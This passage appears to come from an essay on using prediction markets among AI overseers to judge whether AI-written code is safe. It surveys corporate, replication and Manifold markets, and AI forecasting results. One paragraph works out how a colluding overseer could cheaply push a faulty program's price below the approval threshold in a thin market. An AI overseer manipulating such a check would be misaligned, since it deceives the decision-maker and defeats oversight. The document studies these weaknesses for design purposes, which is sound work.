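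Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that managers who expect bad results may prefer vaguer measures of their performance, or may already know about the problems and not want the staff to find out. A price that predicts failure can also count as inside information, which creates legal difficulties for a publicly traded company. Google never ran markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price.

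*Fail Faster*, an essay on Hanson's blog, argues that project bosses oppose these markets because the markets give clear warnings of failure. It expresses the hope that such warnings will one day be as standard as cost accounting, and therefore as hard to suppress.

Some markets closed for non-political reasons. According to *Mantic Monday*, Google's first market closed because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. Employees started another in 2020, and Google Cloud reports that the new market collected over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 people.

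An AI developer under pressure to release a system could have the same motives for ignoring or closing a market of overseers. Accuracy wouldn't protect the market, since those managers objected to an accurate warning. It might help if someone outside the project could see the prices and had to approve closing the market.

### Betting on whether research will replicate

In a replication market, researchers bet on whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. These markets are unusually informative because the organisers also survey the traders before trading starts, which allows a direct comparison between the market's forecast and the average of the same people's opinions.

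Market prices predicted replication results better than a survey did in an early study, but only slightly better in a larger sample. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) found that prices pointed to the right result for 71% of psychology findings, against 58% for the survey. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four projects. The correlation with the actual results was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer.

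One likely reason is that the traders could all read the same papers, so they had little private evidence to pool. Several overseers giving second opinions on the same code would be in a similar position, and a simple average of their opinions may be nearly as good as a market and is much easier to run. The traders also had little money compared with the liquidity of the markets, so they often couldn't move a price to the probability they believed.

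### The few traders who improve the price

A market can give a good forecast even if most of its traders know very little. *Price formation in field prediction markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find the traders who contribute valuable information. Its 2022 preprint applies the method to Almanis, a market on world events that had 2,770 users and used a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Each trader had 1,000 points and the liquidity parameter b was 150, so a single trader could push a price from 0.50 to above 0.999.

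The method treats the price at which a trader last stopped trading as that trader's opinion. Suppose a trader moves a price to 0.60 and others later raise it to 0.75. If the trader has good private evidence and hasn't changed its mind, it should push the price back towards 0.60. For each trader in each market, Bossaerts and colleagues fitted the equation

price change = α + β × (price before the trade − trader's last price).

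They called a trader price-sensitive if β was clearly negative. A stubborn trader with no information would also pass this test, so they also checked whether the trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Price-sensitive traders improved the prices, and their larger trades improved them more. Large trades by everyone else made the prices worse.

On average, only 7.3% of the traders in a market were price-sensitive. The true share of informed traders may be higher, because the method can only detect people who trade at least three times in the same market. In a typical market, about a third of the people who traded that often were price-sensitive.

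Among 152 Almanis markets, those with two or more price-sensitive traders forecast better than those with one or none. The replication markets showed the opposite pattern. Bossaerts and colleagues explain that many of those prices were already good, so informed traders had nothing to correct and no chance to reveal themselves. A decision-maker therefore can't judge a price by counting the price-sensitive traders in the market.

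The test would also miss some of the traders that a market of overseers needs most. Reviewer B in the two-part program contributes by learning from A's trade. A trader that learns this way has no reason to push the price back to its old opinion, so it may not look price-sensitive.

Whether a trader was informed in one market did little to predict whether they were informed in another. The trader who was price-sensitive in the most markets was price-sensitive in 64 and not in 42 others. This supports one of the main arguments for markets, that the operator doesn't have to know in advance who is informed about each question.

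A much larger market shows a similar concentration. Polymarket is a betting site that handles billions of dollars. A working paper on 1.72 million of its accounts, described in the Jerusalem Post, found that about 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. With that many accounts, somebody is likely to know something about almost any question. A decision-maker with four overseers can't count on that, and has to make sure that at least one of them has examined each important piece of evidence.

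### A small push in a thin market

Laboratory studies have mostly found that manipulators do little damage, because other traders correct the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a play-money site whose users could turn their winnings into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, with an average of 27 traders, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. No trade cost more than about $2.

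| Time since the trades | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after 60 days, although the trades contained no information. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible to dollars, prices also recovered only partly over six days, though perhaps a little faster than before.

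Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests two reasons why traders may not fully reverse a price change. Traders who dislike risk won't bet enough to undo all of it. Traders may also take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something, and adjust their opinions towards it. If they adopted the price completely, it would never recover. The second reason is a problem for a market of overseers, because full revelation depends on traders learning from one another's trades, and traders who do this can also be swayed by a trade that carries no information.

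Markets with fewer traders than the median recovered less, closing 17% of the gap in the week after the trades, compared with 33% for the others. Among questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could find a second estimate, the gap closed by 47%, compared with 23% for the rest. Both differences could be due to chance, though they fit the model's predictions. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, the gap closed by only 37%.

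A panel of three or four overseers would be a thinner market than any of these, which all had at least ten traders. The automated market maker doesn't solve the problem, because it pays very little for correcting a small error. Suppose everyone would agree that a program has a 32% chance of being faulty, and the decision-maker rejects any program priced at 0.30 or above. At b = 100, an overseer trying to get the program approved can move the price from 0.32 to 0.27 at an expected loss of only 0.6. Nobody can expect to earn more than 0.6 by moving it back, so an overseer that would have to reread the code to confirm the error probably won't correct it.

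These results give less reason to worry about large price errors. Rasooly and Rozzi think their trades worked partly because a 5-point change still left a plausible price, and that traders might not have believed a much larger change. They also think a determined manipulator could do better by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts.

More money doesn't reliably make prices more accurate either. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) examined several thousand markets on potentially useful questions at Polymarket and Kalshi. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no clear relationship, and many reviews of AI work would have to finish in hours.

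### AI forecasters and AI traders

AI systems have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, a fairly simple bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). That rank overstates its performance, because many entrants answered few questions, and the bot was also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of them. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the same contest, behind two people, and treats the result as a statistical tie because luck plays a large part. AI models have probably matched superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters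 on ForecastBench*.

These results measure forecasting skill. Metaculus entrants state probabilities without trading, so a bot's score there doesn't show whether several bots would do better by trading with each other. Evidence from people suggests that choosing good forecasters matters more than how their forecasts are combined. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets with polls in which forecasters update their probabilities, and found the two about equally accurate. Under both methods, small groups of elite forecasters did better than larger, less select groups. If a company does want a market, the results support using the LMSR, which was more accurate than a double auction, especially on questions with little trading.

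AI systems trade in live markets. Asterisk's article, whose author runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says that AI traders the company put into a play-money market in January 2024 outperformed most of the human traders, using models that are now very old. Automated programs also made a large share of the trades on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, but the price changes still lasted for months. Today's AI traders might correct such errors faster, but a trader's profit is poor evidence of this, because it shows only that the trader did better than the people it traded against.

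The replication markets suggest a way to separate the traders' skill from the effect of trading. The organisers of an AI market could ask every trader for a probability before trading begins, then compare the closing price with the best average of those probabilities. If the price is no more accurate, the decision-maker could save the subsidy and use the average.

### No working market of AI overseers

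None of these companies, sites or tournaments has AI systems bet or stake rewards on whether another AI system's work is safe or correct. An AI company could be running such a market in private. Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned about some corporate markets through interviews and note that there may be others they never heard of.

The field evidence can't show whether AI overseers that have each seen different evidence would combine it by trading or hold it back. It also can't show how a market performs when its traders share blind spots, as AI models often do, whereas the people who bet at Google had different jobs and different reasons to be wrong.

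There is also little evidence on markets that settle without ground truth. Google's employees eventually found out whether a project had met its deadline, and the researchers in replication markets saw the results of the new experiments. Ford came closest to a market without ground truth. It first ran markets on whether focus groups would like new car features, and those markets badly overpriced features that had only lukewarm support among employees. After about two weeks, Ford started paying traders according to the market's own final price instead. Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't get the focus groups' verdicts for those later markets, so nobody outside Ford knows whether the prices became better or worse.
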